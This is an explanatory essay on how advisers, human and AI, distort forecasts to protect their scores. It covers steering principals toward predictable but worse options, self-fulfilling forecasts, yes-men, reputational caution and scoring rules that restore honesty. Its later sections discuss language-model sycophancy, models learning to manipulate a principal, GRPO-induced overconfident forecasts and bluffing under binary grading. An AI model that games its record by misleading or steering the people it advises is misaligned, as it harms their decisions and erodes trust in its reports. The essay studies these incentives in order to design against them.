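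Relative scores also depend on who else is answering. Sempere and Lawsen note that a forecaster could create fake accounts that make bad forecasts on the same questions. An AI developer could get a similar effect by comparing its system only with weak ones. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) mentions more elaborate statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty together with each forecaster's skill. Like the surgeons' report cards, these models can't adjust for difficulty that only the adviser can see.

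Finally, the evaluator can add up scores instead of averaging them, so that a small gain on one question no longer dilutes the gains on others. The scores have to measure improvement over a baseline, because if the evaluator added up raw Brier penalties, an adviser who answered nothing would get the best total. Some baselines still reward easy questions the most. One of Metaculus' scores measures improvement over a forecast of 50%, so an honest forecaster can expect 92 points for a question with a 99% chance of "yes", 28 points at 80% and none for a toss-up.

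Metaculus tournaments score forecasters relative to one another and add up the scores, counting each skipped question as zero. If everyone knows the answer to a question, nobody gains much from it. An adviser can still collect points by copying the crowd on every question, and it can collect them faster on questions that resolve quickly. Fifty forecasts of next month's economic statistics may add more to its total than one good five-year forecast about a war.

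## Steering the decision toward outcomes that score well

An adviser that optimizes its track record will pick easy questions if it can. If its advice determines what the principal does, it can go further and steer the principal toward the option whose outcome is easiest to predict.

Suppose a principal must choose between option A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and option B, which succeeds 5% of the time. The principal asks an adviser for both probabilities, takes the option the adviser reports as more likely to succeed, and then scores the adviser's forecast for that option using the Brier score. Nobody finds out how the other option would have turned out.

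If the adviser is honest, the principal takes A, and the adviser expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser says 4% for A and 5% for B, the principal takes B, and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie reduces the principal's chance of success from 60% to 5% and cuts the adviser's expected penalty by about 80%.

The adviser's record won't reveal the lie about A. The principal never tries A, so the evaluator scores only the honest forecast for B. Over many such decisions, the adviser will look perfectly calibrated.

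The adviser has no reason to lie if the best option is also the most predictable. If A succeeded 97% of the time, the adviser would score better by being honest. The conflict arises when the best option is uncertain and a worse one is almost sure to fail. A government deciding whether to open peace talks may be in this position, since talks might end the war and doing nothing almost certainly won't.

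Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give an example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If traffic is hard to predict on one road and easy to predict on another, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam on the first. Drivers will then take the second road, where the forecaster's predictions are good.

### Forecasts that change the event

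The principal could instead ask for a single forecast of what will happen, without mentioning the options. But people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases, for example, may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. Boeken and colleagues consider an extreme version in which the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, and a lower one allows it, so no forecast can be right.

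Other forecasts make themselves true. Suppose that if an adviser gives a bank a 10% chance of failing, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If the adviser says 99%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts would be correct, but the expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, and lower is better. An adviser who wants the best score therefore has reason to forecast 99% and cause the bank run. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that all strictly proper scores are better in expectation when the outcome is closer to certain, so a forecaster who can influence events has reason to make them more predictable, even if the outcomes are worse.

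Forecasters can avoid these problems by saying what would happen under each response, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues show that exactly one answer is then correct, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. But giving a separate forecast for each option is also what allowed the adviser to steer the principal from A to B.

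### What a scoring rule can't do

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a 2010 result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. If the principal always takes the option that the forecasts favor, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly the best policy. The adviser can slightly change its forecast for a rejected option without affecting the decision or its own score.

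This may not matter much, since a principal can tolerate small errors about options it was right to reject. Othman and Sandholm's other result, which Hudson describes, is more serious. It concerns *symmetric* scoring rules, which treat success and failure alike, as the Brier score does. If the principal always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric rule can guarantee that an adviser seeking a good score will lead it to the option that is best. This is because a symmetric rule gives the same expected score for an option that succeeds 5% of the time as for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

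Scoring advisers by how much they improve on the consensus doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The consensus gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because their forecast for wind matches the consensus. If the expert corrects the forecast for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for having corrected the consensus.

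### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash prove that a scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best policy if every option has some chance of being taken, whatever the adviser reports. One way to do this is to divide the adviser's usual score by the probability with which the principal took the chosen option. The expected penalty is then

Pr(A) × (penalty for A / Pr(A)) + Pr(B) × (penalty for B / Pr(B)) = penalty for A + penalty for B.

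Dividing the penalty by the probability of the option taken cancels that probability in the expected penalty, so the adviser can't gain by changing which option the principal is likely to take. Suppose the principal takes the favored option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. Saying 4% for A adds (0.60 − 0.04)², which raises the expected penalty to about 0.60. Without the division, random choice wouldn't be enough to keep the adviser honest here, because the expected penalty would be 0.22 for honesty and 0.10 for the lie.

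In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated software agents that learned from their scores how to advise a principal. The agents quickly learned to report accurately when the principal chose at random and adjusted the scores accordingly. When the principal always took the favored option, they learned to manipulate the principal, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. So the incentive to steer does not always ruin decisions, at least when several advisers with different information can revise one another's forecasts.

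Choosing at random lowers the principal's chance of success every time, from 60% to 54.5% in the example. The principal can reduce this loss by taking the other option only 1% of the time, but then almost all of the penalty for lying comes from rare, enormous scores. An adviser who says 4% for A will usually escape the penalty, but once in a hundred decisions will receive an average penalty of 55. Hudson notes that training an AI system this way takes more and more data as the probabilities shrink.

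Randomly taking a rejected option is much riskier for a government deciding whether to start a war than for a website choosing between advertisements. Even with a 1% chance of taking the rejected option each time, there is a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 decisions. If that option is catastrophic and irreversible, the risk could easily outweigh the benefit of better advice. The adviser also has to believe that the government will follow through. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option at random, and an adviser who expects the government to ignore the random draw has the same incentive to lie as before.

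The government could rule out catastrophic options in advance and choose at random among the rest. But if it relies on the adviser to identify them, the adviser can exclude any option whose outcome it finds hard to predict by calling that option catastrophic.

Wang and Pfeiffer later proposed scoring forecasts against proxies instead of observed outcomes, so that the principal can always take the favored option.

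### Paying for the principal's results

Othman and Sandholm's second result applies only to symmetric rules, so the principal can avoid it by rewarding success. The simplest method is to give the adviser one point whenever the chosen option succeeds. The adviser then expects 0.60 points from A and 0.05 from B, so it wants the principal to take A. Boeken and colleagues discuss the general version, in which the adviser's score is the value of the outcome to the principal.

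This score rewards good choices but not accurate forecasts. An adviser who gives A a 99% chance of success and B a 1% chance scores as well as one who reports honest estimates. That is a problem if the principal also needs to know whether A is worth doing, or how carefully to prepare for failure.

Subtracting the Brier penalty from the point for success solves this. An honest adviser then expects

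q − q(1 − q) = q²,

where q is the chosen option's chance of success. This is 0.36 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the adviser wants the principal to choose A and also wants to forecast it accurately. The rule is the same as one that Chen and Kash credit to Othman and Sandholm.

If the Brier penalty counted three times as much, the adviser would expect −0.12 from A and about −0.09 from B, and would steer the principal to B again. Boeken and colleagues give a general solution for a principal that knows the options' expected values differ by more than some minimum amount. The accuracy bonus should never exceed that amount, so that no gain in accuracy can outweigh a worse decision.

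The principal can also ask the adviser for only a recommendation. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that suitable payments can make it best for the adviser to recommend the principal's preferred option, without any random choice, if the principal's preferences satisfy a mathematical condition. A principal who wants the highest expected value meets this condition. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies payments that elicit both the best recommendation and an honest forecast of what will happen if the principal follows it.

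All these methods require the principal to put a value on every possible outcome. This is easy for a company that cares only about profit, but much harder for a government comparing a bad peace with a long war. Hudson adds that an outcome may change what the principal values or stop it from reporting the results honestly. If an adviser recommends emergency powers, the people who gain those powers may later be the ones judging the results. Results are also noisy, so a principal that makes only a few major decisions will mostly be rewarding luck.

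Advisers may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to their record. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall. The mayor can remove the incentive to lie by paying the forecaster according to a proper score and deducting the value of the kickback whenever the ceremony is in the hall, but this requires knowing how much the kickback is worth. Boutilier shows how a mayor with only a rough estimate can limit the forecaster's gain from lying, though in general the mayor can't eliminate it. The example is also easier than the choice between A and B, because the mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where the ceremony is held.

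### Removing the reward for predictability

An evaluator could try to remove the reward for predictability directly. The expected Brier score is the square of the forecast's error plus q(1 − q), and an adviser steers in order to reduce the second term. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the first term alone, using repeated outcomes. If an adviser gives a probability of f and a fraction m of n similar attempts succeed, the estimate is

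(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The adviser then gains nothing by steering the principal toward B, but it loses nothing either, because accurate forecasts for A and B score equally well. The method also needs at least two attempts at each option, so it can't score a decision made only once.

Hudson's solution is to use two advisers and give each one its own score minus the other's. If they persuade the principal to choose a more predictable option, both get better scores and the difference doesn't change. An adviser can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about the option the principal chooses.

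Suppose both advisers know that the true probabilities are 60% for A and 5% for B, and the principal judges each option by the more favorable of the two forecasts. If both advisers say 4% for A and 5% for B, the principal takes B and neither adviser outscores the other. But if one adviser honestly says 60% for A, the principal takes A, and that adviser can expect to beat the other by (0.60 − 0.04)², or about 0.31. Exaggeration also fails, because if one adviser says 90% for B, the principal takes B and a rival who says 5% can expect to win by 0.72. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best option and both advisers report honestly about it, and that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

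Witkowski and colleagues found that contests with a prize for first place give forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. Zero-sum scoring avoids this incentive because it rewards advisers by their margin over other advisers, and an honest forecast gives the best expected margin.

The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. If they have different information, a principal that always believes the more favorable forecast tends to choose options that one of them has overestimated. Hudson acknowledges that a principal may be unwilling to ignore half the forecasts when advisers disagree, and shows that with two advisers it can use the average instead. The proof also assumes that the advisers care only about the difference between their scores. If future clients will see each adviser's ordinary Brier score, both advisers would again prefer the principal to choose B.

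Hudson also tested the idea by training models in a toy environment. Zero-sum training improved the accuracy of the forecasts and the principal's results. Models that had learned to manipulate the principal also unlearned it faster and more completely under zero-sum training than when Hudson only removed the incentive to manipulate.

### Safe advice from respected advisers

An adviser may also steer the principal toward options that reveal little about the adviser's ability. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, only a risky recommendation puts the adviser's reputation at stake, so the adviser makes one only if the chance of success is at least L/(L + G), where L is the reputational loss from failure and G is the gain from success. This threshold tends to rise as the adviser becomes more respected, which they call *reputational conservatism*.

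To see why, suppose the evaluator expects risky recommendations to succeed 80% of the time if the adviser is able and 50% of the time if not. The adviser's reputation is the probability that it is able, and it values every percentage point of reputation equally. Bayes' rule gives these figures:

| Reputation beforehand | After a success | After a failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
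| 10% | 15% | 4% | 53% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% | 65% |
| 90% | 94% | 78% | 77% |

The last column also shows the success rate the evaluator expects from an adviser with that reputation, so a respected adviser needs a better chance of success to avoid disappointing the evaluator. The table keeps these expectations fixed, but an evaluator who notices that the adviser has become more selective will expect an even higher success rate, which can raise the threshold further. Holmström's manager stopped investing altogether for this reason.

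If the principal breaks even at 50%, the adviser with a 90% reputation will advise against every risk with a 50% to 77% chance of success, although all of them are worth taking. Each risk it recommends will have at least a 77% chance of success, which makes its record look excellent. *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) finds the same pattern in a related model, where risky advice becomes rarer but more accurate as reputation rises. The chance of success the adviser requires before recommending a risk is sure to rise with reputation only above a certain level of reputation, and only if failure there becomes damaging enough relative to the reward for success.

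In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) add another reason for respected advisers to be cautious. People work harder to carry out their advice. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of being good if an able adviser recommends it and a 50% chance otherwise. If people put in little effort, a good project succeeds only half the time, and a failure lowers the perceived chance that the adviser is able from 50% to 44%, since poor execution may be to blame. With full effort, every good project succeeds, and a failure lowers that chance to 29%. A success raises it to 62% in both cases. Extra effort therefore makes failure more damaging to the adviser without making success more impressive. In this model, patient advisers are more cautious, whereas Klein and Mylovanov found that patience can encourage honesty.

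The principal can lower the threshold by paying a bonus when a risky recommendation succeeds, which adds to the adviser's gain from success. For the adviser who gains 0.05 from success and loses 0.20 from failure, a bonus of 0.15 lowers the threshold from 80% to 50%. But a bonus of 0.75 would lower it to 20%, and the adviser would recommend many risks that aren't worth taking. The right bonus also depends on how much the adviser cares about its reputation. If reputation mattered twice as much, the bonus of 0.15 would lower the threshold only to 62%.

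In Lukyanov and Vlasova's first model, requiring a committee to approve risky recommendations doesn't change the adviser's threshold for making them. A committee that blocks half of them halves both the adviser's expected gain and expected loss, so the adviser recommends the same risks as before. The principal takes fewer of those risks, and the evaluator learns about the adviser's ability more slowly.

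## Avoiding correct calls that are unwelcome

An adviser who can't choose the question or steer the decision may still hold back the right answer because the principal won't like it. An *unwelcome correct call* is advice that is right on the evidence but contradicts what the principal believes or wants, or sounds like something a bad adviser would say. Unlike in herding, the adviser may agree with the other experts. Every official in a defense ministry might privately think a war is going badly, yet not want to tell the minister.

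People take their business away from experts who bring bad news. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emissions inspections in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where they had passed than to one where they had failed. An inspector who correctly fails a car can expect to lose customers. These drivers mostly wanted a certificate, but people who sincerely want good advice can also discourage advisers from giving it.

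### Checking advice against one's own opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a firm that has to judge its workers subjectively. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model, in which a boss needs an estimate of some quantity and a worker can produce a good one by working hard. The boss also has a rougher estimate of their own. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the boss can reward hard work only by paying the worker more when the two estimates are close.

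This works well as long as the worker knows nothing about the boss's opinion. Say the worker's evidence suggests a project will cost $16 million. The boss is trying to estimate the same cost, so the worker's best guess of the boss's figure is also $16 million, and the worker reports it honestly.

Now the worker hears a rumor that the boss expects $10 million. If the rumor and the worker's own evidence are equally good guides to what the boss thinks, the worker earns the most by reporting $13 million. The boss may suspect this but can't work out the worker's evidence from the report, because a worker whose evidence pointed to $14 million and who had heard a rumor of $12 million would also report $13 million. A worker who knows the boss's figure exactly will repeat it, and the boss will learn nothing from the report.

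Prendergast finds that a firm may do better not to tie pay to performance at all, which keeps workers honest but gives them less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. However, many advisers work for their reputation and have no such contract.

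The Overcoming Bias post objects that the model doesn't fit real bosses. In the model, a boss should hide their opinion until the worker has reported, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. The post suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who take disagreement between a manager and their staff as a sign that the manager is incompetent. The manager therefore wants the staff to agree, whatever the evidence.

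Agreement can also make the principal more confident than the evidence warrants. *Set up for a Fall* surveyed a large sample of US chief executives and other top managers and found that those who received more flattery and agreement were more overconfident about their strategic judgment. They were also less likely to change strategy when their company performed badly. Since this is survey evidence, part of the link may exist because overconfident executives attract flatterers.

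### Advice that sounds biased

Being right usually helps advisers who want to look competent, but Morris (2001) shows in *Political Correctness* that a correct call can damage an adviser who wants to look unbiased. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but wasn't soft on communism. If the analyst argued for better relations, people would suspect that they were soft.

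In Morris's model, the principal consults the same adviser about two decisions in turn. A good adviser wants exactly what the principal wants, while a biased one wants the same policy, such as better relations with Cuba, whatever the evidence. The principal doesn't know which kind of adviser it has, but learns after the first decision which policy was right. A good adviser cares about its reputation only because it wants the principal to listen the second time.

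Let half of all advisers be biased, and let an adviser's evidence be right 75% of the time. If good advisers are honest and biased ones always recommend better relations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an adviser is good after a recommendation that proves right:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%.

An adviser who recommends better relations therefore sees their reputation fall from 50% to 43% if the advice is right, and to 20% if it is wrong. An adviser who recommends against better relations gets a reputation of 100% even if the advice is wrong, because a biased adviser would never have given it. Biased advisers may sometimes disguise themselves by recommending against better relations, which makes these changes in reputation smaller, but Morris proves that the changes never reverse direction as long as the advice carries any information.

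A good adviser has to weigh this loss of trust against the harm of misleading the principal now. In Morris's model, the principal picks a point between the two policies and loses the squared distance from the right one. With the numbers above, hiding evidence for better relations adds 0.222 to the expected loss on the first decision. It also makes the principal trust the adviser more, but this reduces the expected loss on an equally important second decision by only 0.019. The adviser should therefore lie only if the second decision matters at least 12 times as much as the first. It could matter that much, because it can stand for all the later decisions on which the adviser hopes to be heard.

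If the future matters enough to advisers, their first round of advice conveys no information. When good advisers start to suppress an unwelcome recommendation, anyone who still makes it looks more biased. The safe recommendation also becomes less informative, so giving it falsely does less harm to the present decision, and good advisers have less reason to be honest. Eventually biased advisers recommend their favorite policy no more often than good advisers do, because nobody would believe them.

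Morris points out that this complete loss of information is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage. The loss also doesn't bias decisions on average, because a rational principal corrects for what advisers leave out. Keeping track of an adviser's reputation also makes biased advisers behave better and helps the principal find out who they are. The principal may end up better or worse off than if it forgot the first round entirely, depending on the model's parameters.

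An adviser that can prove what its evidence was doesn't have this problem. The problem is also less severe if good advisers value telling the truth for its own sake. If equal numbers of advisers are biased in each direction, honest reporting is still possible when there are only two possible messages. With more possible messages, advisers tend to choose moderate ones to avoid looking like either kind of extremist.

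### The mechanic who replaces too many engines

People still consult Morris's adviser, but in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), an honest expert's concern for reputation leads people to stop consulting experts altogether. The expert is a car mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants the customer to get the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether the cars needed them.

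Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the customer and the wrong one costs $200. A good mechanic gains or loses the same amount as the customer. A bad mechanic is right half the time, so hiring one costs the customer $50 on average. If good mechanics are honest, customers should hire any mechanic whose chance of being bad is at most two-thirds.

Start with a mechanic who has only a 1% chance of being bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces every engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The result then unravels in four steps:

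1. After seven replacements in a row, the mechanic has a 56% chance of being bad. One more would raise this to 72%, and nobody would hire them again.
2. If the eighth car needs an engine, a good mechanic is tempted to do a tune-up anyway. This costs the mechanic $300 (losing $200 instead of gaining $100), but it proves that they aren't bad. If each future customer counts for at least 75% as much as the one before, the customers saved are worth at least $300.
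3. The eighth customer can foresee this. A good mechanic would now do a tune-up on every car and be right only half the time, so the customer stays away whatever kind of mechanic it is.
4. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, so the good mechanic will do an unnecessary tune-up after six. The seventh customer stays away, then the sixth, and so on back to the first.

So customers never hire the mechanic, even though there is a 99% chance that the mechanic wants exactly what they want. The problem would not arise if they were certain the mechanic was good. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture, explains that this result requires the extra assumption that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but a very patient mechanic still earns almost nothing on average.

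Letting later customers see how the repairs turned out solves the problem only if this information is perfectly accurate. In *When is Reputation Bad?* (2008), Ely, Fudenberg and Levine apply the argument to doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund. It could also apply to a military adviser who recommends force several times in a row, each time for good reason, and comes to look like someone who always recommends it.

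A few changes to the model avoid the collapse. If at least a third of mechanics made the right repair regardless of their reputation, customers in the example would always be willing to hire. A smaller share may not be enough. Ely and colleagues find that when incorruptible and bad mechanics are both rare, the incorruptible ones have to be far more common than the bad ones. A good mechanic could also prove their honesty without harming the repair, for instance by giving customers enough money that the gift alone makes hiring worthwhile.

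The customers' short horizon also matters. Each visits only once, so has no reason to risk a bad repair to help later customers learn about the mechanic. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable if everyone involved has long-run goals. A government that consults the same adviser for years is in a better position than these customers, although a government that expects to lose the next election may not be.

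### Warnings that never come true

A warning is often unwelcome, and the principal may never find out that it was right. If the principal takes a precaution that works, the event that would have vindicated the adviser doesn't happen.

In the disaster example, the adviser who reports every signal gives 300 warnings in 1,000 decisions, 75 of them correct, and misses 25 disasters. If the principal heeds every warning, those 75 disasters never happen, so an evaluator who judges by what happened will count 300 false alarms and 25 missed disasters, and conclude that the adviser has never been right about danger. If the adviser had said "safe" in those 300 cases, it would have been right 225 times.

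The evaluator could leave heeded warnings out of the record, much as Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that safe advice leaves reputation unchanged. The adviser would escape blame for false alarms but get no credit for the 75 disasters avoided. Its record would contain only the 700 times it said "safe", including the 25 that ended in disaster.

Some events happen whether or not anyone prepares for them. A town that evacuates before a hurricane still finds out whether the hurricane arrives. Even then, a correct 25% warning looks wrong three times out of four. Since precautions pay only when the probability of disaster exceeds the ratio of cost to loss, the weakest warnings worth heeding come with

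(loss / cost) − 1

false alarms for every real disaster. The table shows how quickly this number grows as precautions become cheaper relative to the loss. The last column assumes that the warnings are independent.

| Cost of precaution, as a share of the loss | False alarms per real disaster | Chance that the first ten warnings are all false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 11% |
| 5% | 19 | 60% |
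| 1% | 99 | 90% |

The worse a disaster would be, the lower the probability that usually justifies precautions, so an adviser who is right to warn about the worst disasters can expect to look wrong for a long time. The principal can't tell whom to trust just by tolerating false alarms, because a useless adviser also gives many of them. If disasters happen 10% of the time and an adviser's warnings are right 25% of the time, it takes about 33 warnings for the adviser's results to differ from chance by two standard errors, and at one warning a year, most advisers would have retired by then.

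Giving warnings about one's own work is harder still. An employee who will earn a bonus if a project succeeds has reason to hide early signs of trouble, because the boss might cancel the project. The boss can pay for bad news, but the more they pay, the less the employee loses by letting the project fail. The boss may do better by promising to let some doubtful projects continue.

### Language models that agree with the user

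Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a language model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Like Prendergast's boss, someone who rates an answer often has only their own opinion to check it against. Users also tend to reveal their opinions in their questions, so the model doesn't have to guess them.

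In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it a few days later because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and later acknowledged that such ratings can favor agreeable answers. The update had done well in the automated tests and small user trial that OpenAI relied on, although some expert testers had felt that something was off.

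Agreement isn't always sycophancy, since the user may be right or may know something the model doesn't. The clearest tests of sycophancy are cases where agreeing makes the answer worse. Hu and Zhao's experiment with false analyst ratings came close to such a test, but the models were deferring to a document, and they might treat a user's own opinion differently.

### When unwelcome advice is wrong

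Principals sometimes have good reason to distrust advice they don't like. Consider a principal who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an adviser who is right 75% of the time, with independent errors and both answers equally likely beforehand. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

The principal can reasonably conclude that the adviser is probably mistaken, and think a little less of its ability. But the principal should still want to hear the disagreement, because it lowers the chance that the principal's answer is right from 80% to 57%. That could easily change the decision if a mistake would be serious.

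Rewarding dissent to correct this problem can make advice worse, because advisers offered a large enough bonus for disagreeing will do so even when their evidence supports the principal. Concern for reputation can have the same effect. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, find that managers who know enough about their own ability contradict others too often. People who suspect that advisers only say what is acceptable may also take an unpopular opinion as a sign of honesty, which gives advisers a reason to express one.

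Valsecchi describes a 1996 model by Prendergast and Lars Stole in which an adviser at first overreacts to new evidence, because able people have more to react to and a strong reaction therefore suggests ability. Later the adviser reacts too little, because a big change of mind would suggest that their earlier judgments were poor. The unwelcome call is then one that contradicts the adviser's own record. In a 2007 model by Li, however, changing one's mind can suggest ability if able advisers' evidence improves faster than other people's.

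Decision makers can also be contrarian. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, studies decision makers who want to look capable. They contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often, because following good advice does little to show their own ability. Some don't consult advisers at all, even though the advice is free. Levy finds that advisers who care only about the outcome then distort their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to overreact against them.

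A principal could instead look for an adviser who really sees things differently. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model an adviser who wants the same results as the principal but starts with a different opinion about the facts. Such an adviser works harder to find evidence, partly because it hopes to change the principal's mind and partly because the principal may hold silence against it. But the more their opinions differ, the less of its evidence the adviser reveals, because it withholds findings that would move the principal away from its own view.

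## How an AI adviser comes to optimize its record

Human advisers distort their advice largely to protect their careers. An AI system has no career, and a language model usually doesn't remember its past forecasts, but it can still come to act as though its record mattered to it. Its developer may train it on scored outcomes, or someone may test many systems and keep the one with the best score. The developer may also want an impressive record to show customers. The model may also infer how its answers will be graded and give the ones it predicts the grader will reward.

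These causes predict different behavior, and most of them don't require the model to intend anything.

| What shapes the adviser | What to expect | Who has to intend it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scored outcomes | Whatever the reward favors, including its flaws, whether or not anyone is scoring | Nobody |
| Selection of the best scorer | Worse scores on new questions, and quirks that happened to suit the test | Nobody |
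| A developer who wants an impressive record | Better results in the developer's tests than in other people's | The developer |
| A model that reasons about its grader | Behavior that changes with the model's beliefs about the scoring | The model, in some sense |

### Training on scored forecasts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a fairly small language model. The model was given 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with news headlines from before the forecast date. It stated a probability for each question, and its reward was its negative Brier score, so the training directly optimized its record. The model saw each question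 only once because it could have remembered the outcome on a second pass.

Turtel and colleagues later added 100,000 automatically generated questions and tested the model on 1,265 newer Polymarket questions, combining seven forecasts for each. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which is probably a far larger model. Its average calibration error fell from 8.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Polymarket's prices were better on both measures, at 0.151 and 4.3 points. But simulated one-share bets based on the model's forecasts made a $52 profit, so the forecasts seem to have contained some information that the prices lacked.

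*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward with live questions. Every evening the system chose 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The models had to search the web before answering. Over eight days of training, three small models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. They also got better at kinds of questions they hadn't trained on, such as predicting a number.

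Rewarding a model with a proper score can make its probabilities more accurate, as the theory predicts. It should also weaken the incentive to hedge, since no single forecast matters much.

However, the training algorithm can change what the reward favors. Turtel and colleagues first used GRPO, a popular algorithm that has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Of the resulting model's forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 100%. The model gave one event a probability of 1 while writing that it might be "missing something". When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

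Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model tries two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast's penalty is lower by 0.08 if the event happens and higher by 0.32 if it doesn't, so the 70% forecast is better by 0.04 on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal in size. The 90% forecast then scores better 70% of the time and worse by the same amount 30% of the time, so training favors it. By the same logic, 99% beats 90%. The division makes a proper score reward exaggeration, as the plain gap between forecast and outcome does.

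This problem may not always appear. Han and colleagues also used GRPO, and their models became better calibrated, though they trained on only about 2,600 questions with known outcomes.

The choice of training questions matters too. Han and colleagues had to discard about 36% of their questions because the outcome wasn't available the next evening. Training that needs quick feedback will favor questions that resolve quickly, even if the model itself isn't biased toward them. Their models could also look up prediction market prices and earn rewards by copying them.

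A reward for the final probability also does little to ensure sound reasoning. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model can earn rewards without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. A model that reaches "no" through a bad argument is still rewarded whenever the answer is no. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, some of the model's explanations switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. The researchers reduced the problem by penalizing gibberish and missing explanations.

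### Rewarding guesses

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to bluff, because a guess might earn a point while "I don't know" earns nothing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

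Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know," while the other guesses and gets 10 right. The guesser wins by 70 points to 60, although 30 of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to stop penalizing models for expressing uncertainty. One way is to deduct points for errors. With a deduction of three points per wrong answer, the guesser's score would fall to −20, and guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the guess had more than a 75% chance of being right.

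Another way is to have the model state its confidence and to include calibration in its score. The score could be one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. The same rule stops an adviser from steering the principal toward a predictable failure. Here it leads the model to choose the answer most likely to be right and to report that likelihood accurately. The model will still guess, but it will report low confidence when it does. Without the point for a right answer, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

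### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters on the questions used in tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026, too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. But a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

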